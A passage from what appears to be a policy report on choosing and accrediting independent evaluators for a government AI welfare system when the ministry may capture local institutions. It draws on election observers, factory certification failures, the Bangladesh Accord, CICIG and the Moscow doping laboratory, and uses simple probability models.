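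South Africa, a democracy, has invited such observers, as has Zimbabwe. Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that less democratic governments are more likely to host them. Hosting was more common among countries with closer ties to Russia, the main sponsor of these groups, and among members of regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies. Some governments may therefore invite friendly observers to please an ally or a regional organisation as much as to fool their own voters.

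The effect of the praise depends on who hears it. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Some read that the European Union or the African Union had found it not free and fair, and their ratings of its integrity fell by about two points from an average of 5.1 on a ten-point scale. The two organisations were about equally persuasive, and supporters of both main coalitions changed their minds. Some respondents also read a government rebuttal, which either attacked the observers as ignorant and biased or cited a favourable report from the East African Community, a regional body with a weak record as a monitor. Neither rebuttal restored confidence on average. Strong supporters of the imaginary president found the rebuttals convincing, but opponents became more suspicious.

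Özkaraca and Pratt also put the scenario to 205 current and former American foreign policy officials, in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council. A critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. The government's attack on the observers restored about eight of those points (p = 0.06), and the friendly report had a similar effect (p = 0.09). The attack also made officials less willing to continue aid to Kenya, whereas the friendly report did not. The sample is small, and only about 2% of those invited took part, but the results suggest that friendly observers may help a criticized government more with audiences abroad than with those at home.

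The Kenyan result also complicates the lesson from Tunisia. The observers' identity mattered when Tunisians learned only that observers had been present, but not when Kenyans read that one of two organisations had condemned an election. Perhaps an observer's presence reassures only people who trust that observer, while people believe a bad report from many sources because friendly observers so rarely write one. That would match the earlier model of captured evaluators, in which a fail meant more than a pass. But the countries and questions also differed, so this is a guess.

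An AI equivalent would be easy to set up. A friendly regional organisation could found an "institute for trustworthy AI", receive a demonstration of the welfare system, try a few dozen claims the ministry had selected, and issue a two-page statement that the system met international standards. If another laboratory then reported thousands of wrongful rejections, the ministry could tell its lenders that experts disagreed. Nobody appears to have counted evaluators of this kind. They would cost less than an election mission because they would not have to send people. Outsiders would also find them harder to identify, since AI evaluators have not agreed on methods. Warning signs would include a verdict that came too quickly for serious testing, no full report, and no record of failing a system.

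### How far the comparison holds

Voters know from experience what an election is, and they know roughly what a stuffed ballot box would mean. But few people could say what testing an AI model involves or whether 500 sample claims are enough.

This difference could make an evaluator's identity more important. People who can't judge a method have to rely mostly on who used it, and in Tunisia the news about the Arab League had its largest effect on people who had not already heard about any observers. The difference could also make evaluations matter less. Only about a third of Tunisians had heard anything about the observers' verdicts, even though the observers were judging historic national elections. A technical report on a welfare system would probably reach far fewer people.

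Because claimants lack technical knowledge, it is also unclear whether they would react to a friendly evaluator as the Kenyan citizens did or as the American officials did. Like the officials, they have no direct view of the model. But a woman whose disability claim the system has wrongly rejected knows it has made at least one mistake, and an official statement can't easily convince her otherwise. She can't tell whether her case is one of ten or one of ten thousand, and the evaluation should find that out. Özkaraca and Pratt doubt that distance alone explains the gap between their two groups, because the Kenyans were also willing to change their minds when observers criticised the election.

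Elections also attract several observer missions at once, so the public can compare verdicts. An AI developer may give only one laboratory access, and the public would then have no other report to compare with a lenient one. A developer can also change a model the week after the test, whereas an election's result is fixed. Finally, all these experiments measured what people said in a survey or simulation shortly after receiving information. None followed people long enough to learn whether acceptance led anyone to appeal, protest or change a policy.

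The experiments therefore suggest only that expert reputation is a poor guide to local acceptance, so an evaluator should find out how people see its competence and neutrality before the work begins. It can't use the experiments to predict whom the claimants will trust.

### Ranking the audiences

The investigator can start with the result she wants, such as the reopening of wrongly rejected claims, and identify who would have to accept the evaluator for that to happen. She can't choose which audience to favour by counting supporters, because some can do much more than others.

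In the imagined country, the ministry could correct the system itself. Claimants could take the report to court, if the judge accepted it as evidence. A development bank could make its next loan payment depend on a correction. All of this requires the ministry to let the evaluator test the system in the first place. Let $a$ be the chance that it does. For a report that finds a serious fault, let $m$ be the chance that the ministry acts on it, $q$ the chance that claimants take it to court, $j$ the chance that the court then accepts it and orders a correction, and $l$ the chance that the lender insists on one. If these events are independent, the chance of a correction is

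$$P = a\,\bigl[1 - (1-m)(1-qj)(1-l)\bigr]$$

Suppose that the investigator has to choose between two equally competent laboratories, one that the ministry prefers and one that the claimants prefer.

| | Ministry's preference | Claimants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry gives access ($a$) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Ministry acts on the report ($m$) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Claimants go to court ($q$) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
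| Court orders a correction ($j$) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lender insists ($l$) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a correction ($P$) | 24% | 31% |

The claimants' laboratory is the better choice here, even though the ministry is much less likely to let it in. It would stop being the better choice if its chance of access fell below about 40%. The ministry's acceptance therefore matters a lot for access but little for any other purpose. The evaluator needs permission from the ministry and the developer, but not their approval, because both gain from a false pass. It should make concessions to them only in return for access.

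The ranking depends on which institutions are captured. If the courts also serve the ministry, and $j$ is 0.1 for both laboratories, the chance of a correction is about 19% with either. Claimants' willingness to sue then makes little difference, and the lender becomes the most important audience. Raising $l$ from 0.3 to 0.6 for the claimants' laboratory would raise its chance of a correction to 32%. Lenders are also the audience most like the American officials whom a friendly report partly persuaded, so the evaluator should explain to them in advance how to recognise a friendly report.

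All these probabilities are guesses, and the investigator should try several values before relying on the answer. The formula also counts claimants only as possible litigants, though they are the people who suffer from the system's mistakes. If two choices offer similar chances of a correction, she should prefer the one that claimants accept. Involving them in the work may affect their trust (see "Giving local people a part in the evaluation").

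The laboratory shouldn't weaken its tests to gain any audience's acceptance. Tunisians found the Arab League's observers reassuring despite their short visits and improvised methods, but a laboratory that copied those methods might become popular while missing most of the faults. It can translate its report or explain its funding to win people over, but it shouldn't drop a test because an audience might dislike the result.

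## Choosing between foreign, international, local and mixed evaluators

Once the investigator knows whose acceptance she needs, she can compare possible evaluators. In a country where the ministry controls the local laboratories, a foreign evaluator may be more independent, but it still depends on somebody and may be unable to read a claimant's file.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | Independence from the local captor | Other dependencies | Technical skill | Language and context | Cost |
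|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign audit firm | High at headquarters, lower in a local branch | Fees, other contracts with the developer or ministry | Good on records and procedures, variable on models | Weak without local staff | High |
| Foreign AI safety institute | High | Its own government's trade and foreign policy | High, mostly on catastrophic risks | Weak | High, though its government may pay |
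| Intergovernmental team | High while the host lets it stay | Member states, donors | High if it can recruit | Mixed | High |
| Local university or civil-society group | Varies, since the state may fund or license it | Foreign grants, political allies | Often short of engineers and computers | Strong | Low |
| Local company | Low if the state is a major customer | Developers' fees | Variable | Strong | Low to medium |
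| Mixed panel | Depends on whether one captor can reach every member | Several, which may offset one another | High if members divide the work well | Strong if local members choose the cases | Highest |

These ratings describe typical cases, and a particular candidate may be much better or worse. An audit firm's local branch may sell tax advice to much of the government, so the investigator should find out who its customers are. The ministry probably can't pressure a foreign AI safety institute, but the institute's own government may want the sale to go through if the developer is from the same country.

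Foreign evaluators may also be unable to get the claimants' records because, as Dias notes, many developing countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad. These laws are expensive even for local evaluators such as AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, which had to adopt a technique that keeps the data on local devices.

Local companies with international clients may have some protection, because they could survive losing the ministry's business. One practitioner told Dias that the companies in developing countries that do AI assurance are mainly those with such clients, because of laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Civil-society groups have less money but can be stubborn, and local monitors have done important work in Uzbekistan's cotton fields and Indonesia's forests ("Giving local people a part in the evaluation").

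### Public or private auditors

Other industries have had to decide whether the state should audit companies itself or leave the work to private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in nine auditing regimes as governments were setting up the first AI safety institutes. Eight were American and covered airworthiness, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's, for large online platforms.

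For each regime, the study recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. It also scored how "critical" the audits were, based on possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. In American aviation, for example, officials take a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

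Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, independence matters more than cost, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms become more attractive when there are many audits to do and little of the information is sensitive.
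3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

By the same logic, public bodies would take a direct part in tests of advanced AI that involve a model's inner workings or sensitive information about dangerous abilities. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a developer's management and security and run standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues estimated the staff required by scaling other regulators' staffing to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. The aviation regulator's roughly 1,800 auditing staff implied 600 to 900 people for AI, and the accounting regulator's staffing implied fewer than 30. They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds.

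The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. It assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the audit, so its evidence shows how governments divide the work rather than which division catches the most faults.

It also assumes an honest state, most clearly in the first step. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent of the company because they are open to public scrutiny. In the imagined country, though, the ministry bought the welfare system and the government wants it to pass. The more harm the system could do, the stronger the case would be, by this logic, for letting that government test it. An auditor appointed by the ministry, or a private firm under its supervision, would be little better. The second step has a similar weakness, because a public laboratory may lack staff when the government prefers it that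 way. Stein and colleagues assume private developers, base their staffing estimates on an advanced economy, and leave regulatory capture to future research.

The logic is still useful if the investigator replaces "public" with "outside the captor's control". A critical audit then needs an evaluator whom the captor cannot appoint, defund or silence, and the investigator considers skills only after establishing this independence.

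### A foreign certifier in Karachi

SA8000, the factory labour standard that Bartley studied, belongs to Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit in New York. Its affiliate, SAAS, accredits the firms that certify factories. On 20 August 2012, one of those firms, the Italian company RINA, certified Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi that made jeans for a German retailer. On 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

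RINA never visited the Karachi factory it certified, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). A Pakistani company called RI&CA inspected it between 25 June and 5 July, and RINA supervised RI&CA by telephone and at meetings outside Pakistan. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* notes that SAAS had accredited RINA but not RI&CA. A buyer who trusted the certificate because of the Italian name on it was therefore relying on a local firm without that accreditation.

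There had been warnings about that firm. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, about five times the rate of Bureau Veritas, a larger auditor that awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. A British monitor reported his concerns to SAI, and SAAS increased its oversight but did nothing more. Pakistan's commerce ministry also offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an inspection, and paid the full amount only if they passed. In 2011 SAI advised the three certifiers working in Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued. So a government that wanted more exports had given an inspector a reason to pass factories, even though the certifier was Italian.

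Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, had already found a locked fire exit each time he examined the factory, in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, for a European clothing company that was considering buying from it. Managers showed him forms on which employees had supposedly confirmed their safety training, but the employees told him they had never had the training or signed the forms. Shaikh was a second-party inspector because he worked for a possible customer, while RINA was a third party. But Shaikh's client wanted to know about faults, whereas the factory chose and paid RINA to audit it ("Appointing, paying and re-checking evaluators").

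RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was inspected and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. Managers can lock a door after an inspector leaves, but Shaikh found the locked exit in the same month that RI&CA finished its inspection. An official inquiry also found that the building had no fire alarms and an illegally built wooden mezzanine, which are harder to explain as recent changes. RINA has refused to release the inspection report, so outsiders cannot check what RI&CA saw.

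The cause of the fire remains in dispute. A court sentenced two members of a political party to death in 2020 for starting it, but Pakistan's Supreme Court overturned their convictions in June 2026, Dawn reports. The locked exits would have trapped workers whether the fire was accidental or deliberate.

The certifiers faced few consequences. SAI and SAAS stopped RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan and banned subcontracting there. *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013), a report by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, describes how SAI cited confidentiality when labour groups asked who else had bought from the factory, which victims' families needed to know to seek compensation. In 2018 a group of survivors, relatives, unions and campaigners complained to Italy's National Contact Point, which handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. RINA denied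 breaking the guidelines, joined the mediation and then refused to sign the settlement. In December 2020 the Contact Point recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture and check risks more carefully in countries like Pakistan. It could not publish the mediator's report because RINA did not agree.

An investigator who hires a foreign firm to test the welfare system should ask who will do the testing, who employs them and whether the accreditor has examined that employer. If a local subcontractor will do the testing, she should judge it as a local company and consider any ties it has to the ministry.

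### Independent inspectors in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing companies and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement that more than 200 companies eventually signed. It was legally binding, and unions could take a company to arbitration for breaking it. In January 2018 one company agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

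The Accord employed the inspectors and the clothing companies funded it, so factories could neither choose nor dismiss the inspectors. The Accord published their reports, and if a factory refused to make repairs, every company in the agreement had to stop buying from it. The inspectors therefore had a power that RINA's certificate lacked, because a factory could lose most of its customers after a bad report and could not hire another auditor instead.

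By late 2014 the inspectors had visited about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. At the end of its time in Bangladesh, the Accord reported that factories had corrected about nine-tenths of the hazards from the first inspections. The RMG Sustainability Council then replaced it. According to the Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories by 30 June 2026 and had confirmed that 81% of them were corrected. The method of calculating progress changed in January, so the lower percentage doesn't show that safety got worse. Inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards, almost two-fifths, on later visits, so a single inspection, however honest, would have missed them or happened before they arose.

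According to the report, factories said they had dealt with 73% of 23,871 boiler faults, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%. Much of this gap may reflect a backlog, since regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025. All these figures count repairs and don't show how many lives the repairs saved, or how many hazards factories would have fixed without the Accord.

The Accord could force companies to stop buying from a factory, but it needed Bangladesh's permission to keep operating there. Its original term ended on 31 May 2018. Smart Jeans, a supplier that felt wronged by the Accord, petitioned the High Court, which barred the government from extending the term, according to *Accord's extension runs into trouble*, a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The government had been willing to grant six more months.

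In May 2019, the Supreme Court's appellate division ended a year of uncertainty by accepting a deal between the Accord and the garment manufacturers' association. The Accord would leave after 281 working days and hand over its staff and operations to the new RMG Sustainability Council, whose board would include the manufacturers' association, clothing brands and trade unions. The International Accord's *RSC* dates the handover to 1 June 2020.

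The manufacturers reasonably complained that, under the Accord, foreign companies and unions could decide which Bangladeshi factories survived, while the factories' owners had no vote. But giving the owners seats on the board meant that they helped to govern the inspectors who judged their buildings. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, also points out that the new council cannot legally force brands to stop buying from factories that fail to make repairs. The council still inspects factories and publishes figures, but it is harder to tell whether its inspectors are as strict as the Accord's, because a count of hazards leaves out any that inspectors choose to overlook.

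### International investigators in Guatemala

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) combined foreign leadership with local legal powers. The United Nations and Guatemala signed the agreement creating it in December 2006, and the agreement took effect in September 2007. Guatemala's Constitutional Court had rejected an earlier plan because the plan would have let an international body prosecute people. CICIG could investigate criminal networks inside the state and join cases as an additional party, but Guatemalan prosecutors brought the charges in Guatemalan courts. The UN Secretary-General appointed the commissioner, and foreign donors provided roughly $15 million a year, so no Guatemalan official could dismiss the commissioner or cut the budget.

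In April 2015 CICIG and the prosecutors exposed a customs fraud known as La Línea, in which importers paid bribes to avoid duties. President Otto Pérez Molina had resisted extending CICIG's mandate, but he agreed a week later under pressure at home and from the United States. By September the evidence implicated him, and he resigned and went to jail. Over its lifetime CICIG worked with prosecutors on more than 120 cases, which produced about 400 convictions. In polls, around 70% of Guatemalans said they trusted it, far more than trusted their own congress or courts.

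Jimmy Morales became president after campaigning against corruption. In January 2017 the authorities arrested his brother and son on fraud charges, but a court later acquitted them. That August CICIG and the attorney general asked to have Morales's immunity lifted so that they could investigate his campaign financing. Two days later he ordered CICIG's commissioner, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order. In 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew CICIG's mandate and barred Velásquez from returning to Guatemala. In January 2019 he tried to end the agreement immediately, and the court stopped him again. But no court could make him renew the mandate, and it expired in September 2019.

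CICIG had the local acceptance that many foreign evaluators lack, but it was still shut down. It was vulnerable because the government it was investigating had to renew its mandate every few years. It also depended on donors, and in 2018 the American senator Marco Rubio held up $6 million for CICIG over its part in the prosecution of a Russian family. When CICIG left, its foreign staff could go home, but its Guatemalan partners lost their protection. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the head of the special prosecutor's office that had worked with CICIG. He fled abroad, as did many other prosecutors and judges.

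CICIG investigated crimes, whereas an AI evaluator would normally have far weaker powers and threaten fewer people with prison, so a welfare ministry might tolerate one for longer. But the timing of consent would matter much as it did for CICIG. The ministry is most likely to accept an outside evaluator before anyone knows what the evaluation will find, so the agreement should run until the results are published, without the ministry having to renew it.

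### What local evaluators can afford

Mixed arrangements need capable local partners, but governments in poorer countries have set aside little money for AI safety. Dias compares India's and Brazil's initial allocations for trust and safety with the 2025 budgets of AI safety institutes elsewhere.

| Country or region | Allocation (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| United States | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 65 |
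| European Union | 51 |
| Canada | 36.5 |
| Brazil | about 7 |
| India | about 2 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable because initial allocations and annual budgets may cover different periods and tasks. But differences in accounting can't explain a 41-fold gap between India and the United States.

The cost of a large test is easier to estimate. Stanford's HELM tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task, using about 17.4 million queries. Its access fees of about $38,000 would have been about 2% of India's allocation. The models that the researchers ran themselves needed 19,500 hours of processor time, which would take one processor more than two years, or eight processors over three months. Dias reports that renting processors from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power, and that the United States has 75% of the world's processor clusters. HELM dates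 from 2022, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a laboratory would pay for a similar test today.

A national institute could afford one such run, but would find it harder to pay the people who decide what to test and check the answers. Before their first experiment, evaluators adapting a well-known English test of bias for India had to review the question templates by hand, hire people to judge whether the templates made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, have translators check the results and devise new measures. Trained staff are scarce, and many leave for better pay abroad.

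Testing the welfare system would require much less computing than HELM did. Suppose a local legal-aid group takes a random sample of 500 rejected claims and compares each decision with the claimant's file. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of them, the group could estimate the true rate to within about two percentage points. At two hours a file, the work would take one person about six months. Most of that work is reading, and people who know the language and the benefit rules would do it better than a foreign engineer.

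The members of a panel can therefore divide the work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators can write some tests without access to the model being tested. The local group could write test claims before the developer agrees to anything, and a foreign institute with computers and model access could run them. But Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that people may need to know much about how a test was developed to interpret its results. If the foreign institute interprets the results alone, it may mistake an ordinary rejection letter for an error, or an error for an ordinary rejection letter, so the local group should help judge them too.

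### When a second evaluator is worth the cost

Suppose that the imagined country now requires two evaluators to pass the welfare system, and that each has a 50% chance of being captured ($c = 0.5$). As before, 60% of systems are sound, an honest evaluator misses 10% of faults ($b = 0.1$), and a captured evaluator passes everything. One evaluator's pass gives a 73% chance that the system is sound. The value of a second pass depends on the chance that both evaluators are captured at once. Call that chance $r$. If honest evaluators' misses are independent, the chance that a faulty system passes both is

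$$f = r + 2(c-r)\,b + (1-2c+r)\,b^2$$

The three terms cover the cases where both evaluators are captured, only one is, and neither is. If a system passes both evaluations, the chance that it is sound is $s/(s+(1-s)f)$, where $s$ is 0.6.

If the two evaluators are captured independently, $r$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and a system that passes both evaluations has an 83% chance of being sound. If one captor controls either both evaluators or neither, $r$ is 0.5 and that chance falls to 75%.

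| Evaluators | Chance that both are captured ($r$) | Faulty systems that pass, of 400 | Chance that a passed system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 220 | 73.2% |
| Two, with one captor for both | 0.50 | 202 | 74.8% |
| Two, captured independently | 0.25 | 121 | 83.2% |
| Two, rarely captured together | 0.10 | 72 | 89.2% |
| Two, never captured together | 0 | 40 | 93.8% |

If the two evaluators are never captured at the same time, a pass from both is as strong evidence as a pass from one evaluator known to be honest, even though each has an even chance of being captured. The investigator can therefore look for two evaluators whom the same people are unlikely to corrupt at the same time, rather than an incorruptible one, which may be impossible to find.

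In the table, the first evaluator passes an average of 820 of every 1,000 systems, and the second has to test all 820. If capture is independent, the second evaluator stops 99 faulty systems, or one for about every eight evaluations. If one captor controls both evaluators, the second stops only 18, or one for about every 46. When capture is independent, adding the second evaluator is therefore worth the cost if the harm from one faulty system exceeds the cost of about eight evaluations. A welfare system that wrongly rejects thousands of people would easily do that much harm.

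The two evaluators could share much of the technical work, including the computers and the test claims, then judge the results separately. Even if they use the same test results, so that honest evaluators would miss the same faults, a pass from both still gives an 82% chance that the system is sound, provided that the capture of one is independent of the capture of the other. Sharing the work no longer helps if the ministry can influence the shared test, because it would then have captured both evaluators at once.

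Nationality does not predict $r$ well. A foreign institute and a local university may have no funders in common and still both want the system to pass, because the institute's government hopes to sell it and the university's government has already bought it. If the two governments negotiate the purchase together, they may also pressure the evaluators together. Two local evaluators, one supported by trade unions and the other by private hospitals, might be harder to capture at the same time than the institute and the university.

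Requiring two passes also gives each evaluator a veto. An evaluator who serves one of the developer's competitors could block a sound system indefinitely, and one who serves the ministry could keep delaying to keep a fault out of the news. If the evaluators have to sign a single report, the more cautious one can also weaken the other's findings. Separate reports are safer, and when they disagree, someone else can repeat the disputed tests, which costs less than repeating the whole evaluation.

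For the welfare system, the investigator might pair a foreign institute from a country with no stake in the sale with a legal-aid group funded by its members' subscriptions. The institute would run the model, the group would choose the claims and check them against the files, and each would publish its own conclusions. This panel would be worthwhile as long as the ministry could not stop either from publishing. If the ministry could easily close the legal-aid group, a second foreign evaluator with hired translators might be the better choice, even though it would understand the claimants less well.

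## Accrediting evaluators when the national accreditor is distrusted

A judge or lender who receives the two evaluators' reports will want to know whether the evaluators are competent and impartial. Normally the national accreditor would vouch for them, but in the imagined country the ministry appoints the accreditor's head. The investigator has to find another body to vouch for the evaluators, or give readers enough evidence to judge for themselves.

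### How accreditation works

An accreditor follows much the same steps whether the applicant tests drinking water or certifies factories.

1. The applicant states which activities it wants accreditation for (its "scope") and sends in its methods, staff qualifications and ownership.
2. Assessors compare these documents with the relevant standard and can stop there if the gaps are too large.
3. Assessors visit the applicant's offices, read past files and watch its staff carry out a real test or audit. This is a witnessed audit.
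4. The applicant corrects any faults. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit it.
5. The accreditor keeps checking. It must assess a sample of the work at least every two years and repeat the whole assessment within five.
6. If the evaluator's work deteriorates, the accreditor can narrow its scope, suspend it or withdraw the accreditation.

ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, requires an accreditor to manage threats to its impartiality and bars it from competing with the bodies it accredits. But it allows government departments to be accreditors, so a minister's power over the accreditor isn't automatically a breach. Other standards apply to the evaluators.

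| Standard | Who has to meet it | What their clients receive |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate for the product, process or service |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate for how an organisation manages something, such as quality |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Certifiers of AI management systems, on top of ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI |

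ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits. The resulting certificate covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, so a developer could hold one while its welfare system rejected valid claims. Accrediting evaluators as testing laboratories would be more relevant to claimants, but they would first need a reliable method for testing such systems.

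Independence can also be a matter of degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors partly by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by a second team in the same reporting line and then a separate organisation that the audited party pays. The top grade goes to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited party. If the developer is the audited party, a laboratory that the ministry appoints and pays could therefore earn the top grade even though the ministry wants the system to pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that they assume the parties don't collude outside the channels their grades cover, but that assumption fails here.

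Witnessed audits can easily miss this kind of favouritism. Suppose the laboratory tests 40 systems a year, four of them for the ministry, and the accreditor watches two tests chosen at random. It has a 19% chance of seeing a ministry test in any one year and a 57% chance over four years, and the staff will know they are being watched. An honest accreditor can choose the ministry's tests on purpose instead of relying on chance, but a captured one can deliberately avoid them.

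### What accreditation is worth

The earlier model shows how much a captured accreditor matters. Suppose 100 laboratories apply and half are captured. An honest accreditor accepts all 50 honest laboratories and detects and rejects 60% of the captured ones, so 20 of the 70 laboratories it accredits (29%) are captured. If the accreditor accepts every applicant, the share stays at 50%. A captured accreditor may also refuse laboratories for being honest. If it refuses half of the honest laboratories and accepts all the captured ones, 50 of the 75 it accredits (67%) are captured.

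As before, 60% of AI systems are sound, honest laboratories miss 10% of faults and captured laboratories pass everything.

| Accreditor | Accredited laboratories that are captured | Chance that a system they pass is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, detects 60% of captured laboratories | 29% | 81% |
| Accepts everybody | 50% | 73% |
| Accepts all captured laboratories and half of the honest ones | 67% | 68% |

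Accreditation from the last of these accreditors counts against a laboratory. All the laboratories that accreditor refused are honest, so a pass from one of them would mean a 94% chance that the system was sound. In reality, some of the refused laboratories would be incompetent, but the investigator should still find out why an accreditor refused a laboratory before she rules it out.

### How accreditors check one another

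Accreditors have to persuade foreign buyers and regulators that their accreditations can be trusted. They do this through mutual recognition agreements, under which accreditors in different countries accept one another's accreditations. To join, an accreditor undergoes peer evaluation, in which a team from other accreditors examines its files, visits its offices and watches its assessors at work. Another team normally returns every four years. Regional groups, such as IAAC in the Americas, run much of this process. IAAC's *International Recognition* describes how a team of independent peers examines a regional group before the global body recognises it.

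Until the end of 2025, accreditation had two global bodies, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspectors and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. They decided to merge in 2019, and their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), began work on 1 January 2026 with 156 accreditors already admitted, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditor. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, published by UKAS, Britain's accreditor, reports that Global ACI covers 142 countries and has replaced the two old recognition agreements with one. Existing accreditations remain valid during the change, according to SAC, Singapore's accreditor.

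The merger simplified the system but left accreditors to judge one another, and they have several reasons to be slow to expel a captured member. Peer evaluators mostly examine procedures and a sample of files, and a captured accreditor can keep excellent files. The evaluators' own organisations will be evaluated in turn, perhaps by a team that includes the member they criticised. Many countries also have only one accreditor, so expelling it would hurt honest laboratories and exporters.

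Complaining is also expensive for the accreditor that does it. Suppose that a captured member damages trust in everyone's accreditations, and that this costs the 156 members $5 million, split evenly at about $32,000 each. If one accreditor must spend $60,000 to gather the evidence and argue the case, it loses money by complaining, although the group would gain more than 80 times what the complaint cost. Stigler described the same imbalance in regulation. The group could reduce it by paying for investigations from a common fund, or by suspending only the part of a member's scope in which it has shown favouritism.

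### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that test athletes for banned drugs, so each laboratory has a foreign accreditor. WADA also requires them to hold ordinary ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. The Moscow laboratory had both accreditations while it helped the Russian state hide positive tests.

Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, described the method in two reports in 2016. From late 2011, whenever an initial screening of an athlete's urine was positive, the laboratory told the sports ministry before reporting anything to WADA. The deputy minister then decided whether to protect the athlete. "Save" meant the laboratory should record the sample as negative, and "quarantine" meant it should continue the normal process. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts worked in the laboratory,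 so staff passed samples through a hole in the wall at night. Security service officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and clean urine the athletes had given months earlier replaced the original.

WADA had noticed a problem at the laboratory but treated it as one of quality. In late 2013 its disciplinary committee threatened to suspend the laboratory unless it made its results more reliable, and the laboratory satisfied WADA in time for the Olympics. The laboratory had capable chemists, but better quality control could not stop a minister from choosing which of their results to report.

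Insiders exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA in 2010, but WADA believed it had no power to investigate. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner, then took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which aired a documentary in December 2014. A WADA commission under Dick Pound then found that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had ordered the destruction of more than 1,400 samples shortly before a WADA visit. WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015 and revoked its accreditation in April 2016. Rodchenkov fled to the United States and described the Sochi operation to The New York Times in May 2016.

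McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the manipulation or benefited from it. Proving individual cases was much harder, partly because the samples were gone, and in 2017 WADA accepted the closure of 95 of the first 96 cases. The evidence for the scheme as a whole is strong because it includes emails, laboratory data and marks on the bottles as well as Rodchenkov's testimony.

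WADA afterwards created an investigations department and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It also tightened its laboratory standard to require laboratories to be independent of organisations that could put pressure on staff. UKAS reports that in April 2026 WADA signed a memorandum of understanding with Global ACI.

AI accreditors could copy the whistleblower channel at little cost. They should also plant tests differently from WADA, which sent laboratories disguised samples to check their skill. The ministry had no reason to interfere with a sample that didn't appear to belong to an athlete it protected. An accreditor that plants faulty AI systems should therefore attach the name of the ministry or its favourite supplier to some of them, as in the earlier test for favouritism.

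### Four ways round a captured accreditor

The investigator can turn to a foreign or regional accreditor, an accreditor that works for a scheme owner, or a public register that evaluators can join without being assessed.

| Way round | Cost | Sovereignty | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation from abroad | High for each applicant, since assessors must travel and may need interpreters | A foreign body judges local evaluators | Good abroad, but local law may require the national accreditor |
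| Accreditor shared by several states | High to set up, lower for each state afterwards | Each government gives up sole control | Strong if the member states' laws accept it |
| Accreditor working for a scheme owner | Certifiers pay, and pass the cost to their clients | The state has no part in the decision | By contract only, unless a law or purchaser refers to the scheme |
| Public register without a gatekeeper | Low for evaluators, but readers have to study the evidence | Little loss, though a government may object to a register kept abroad | None by itself |

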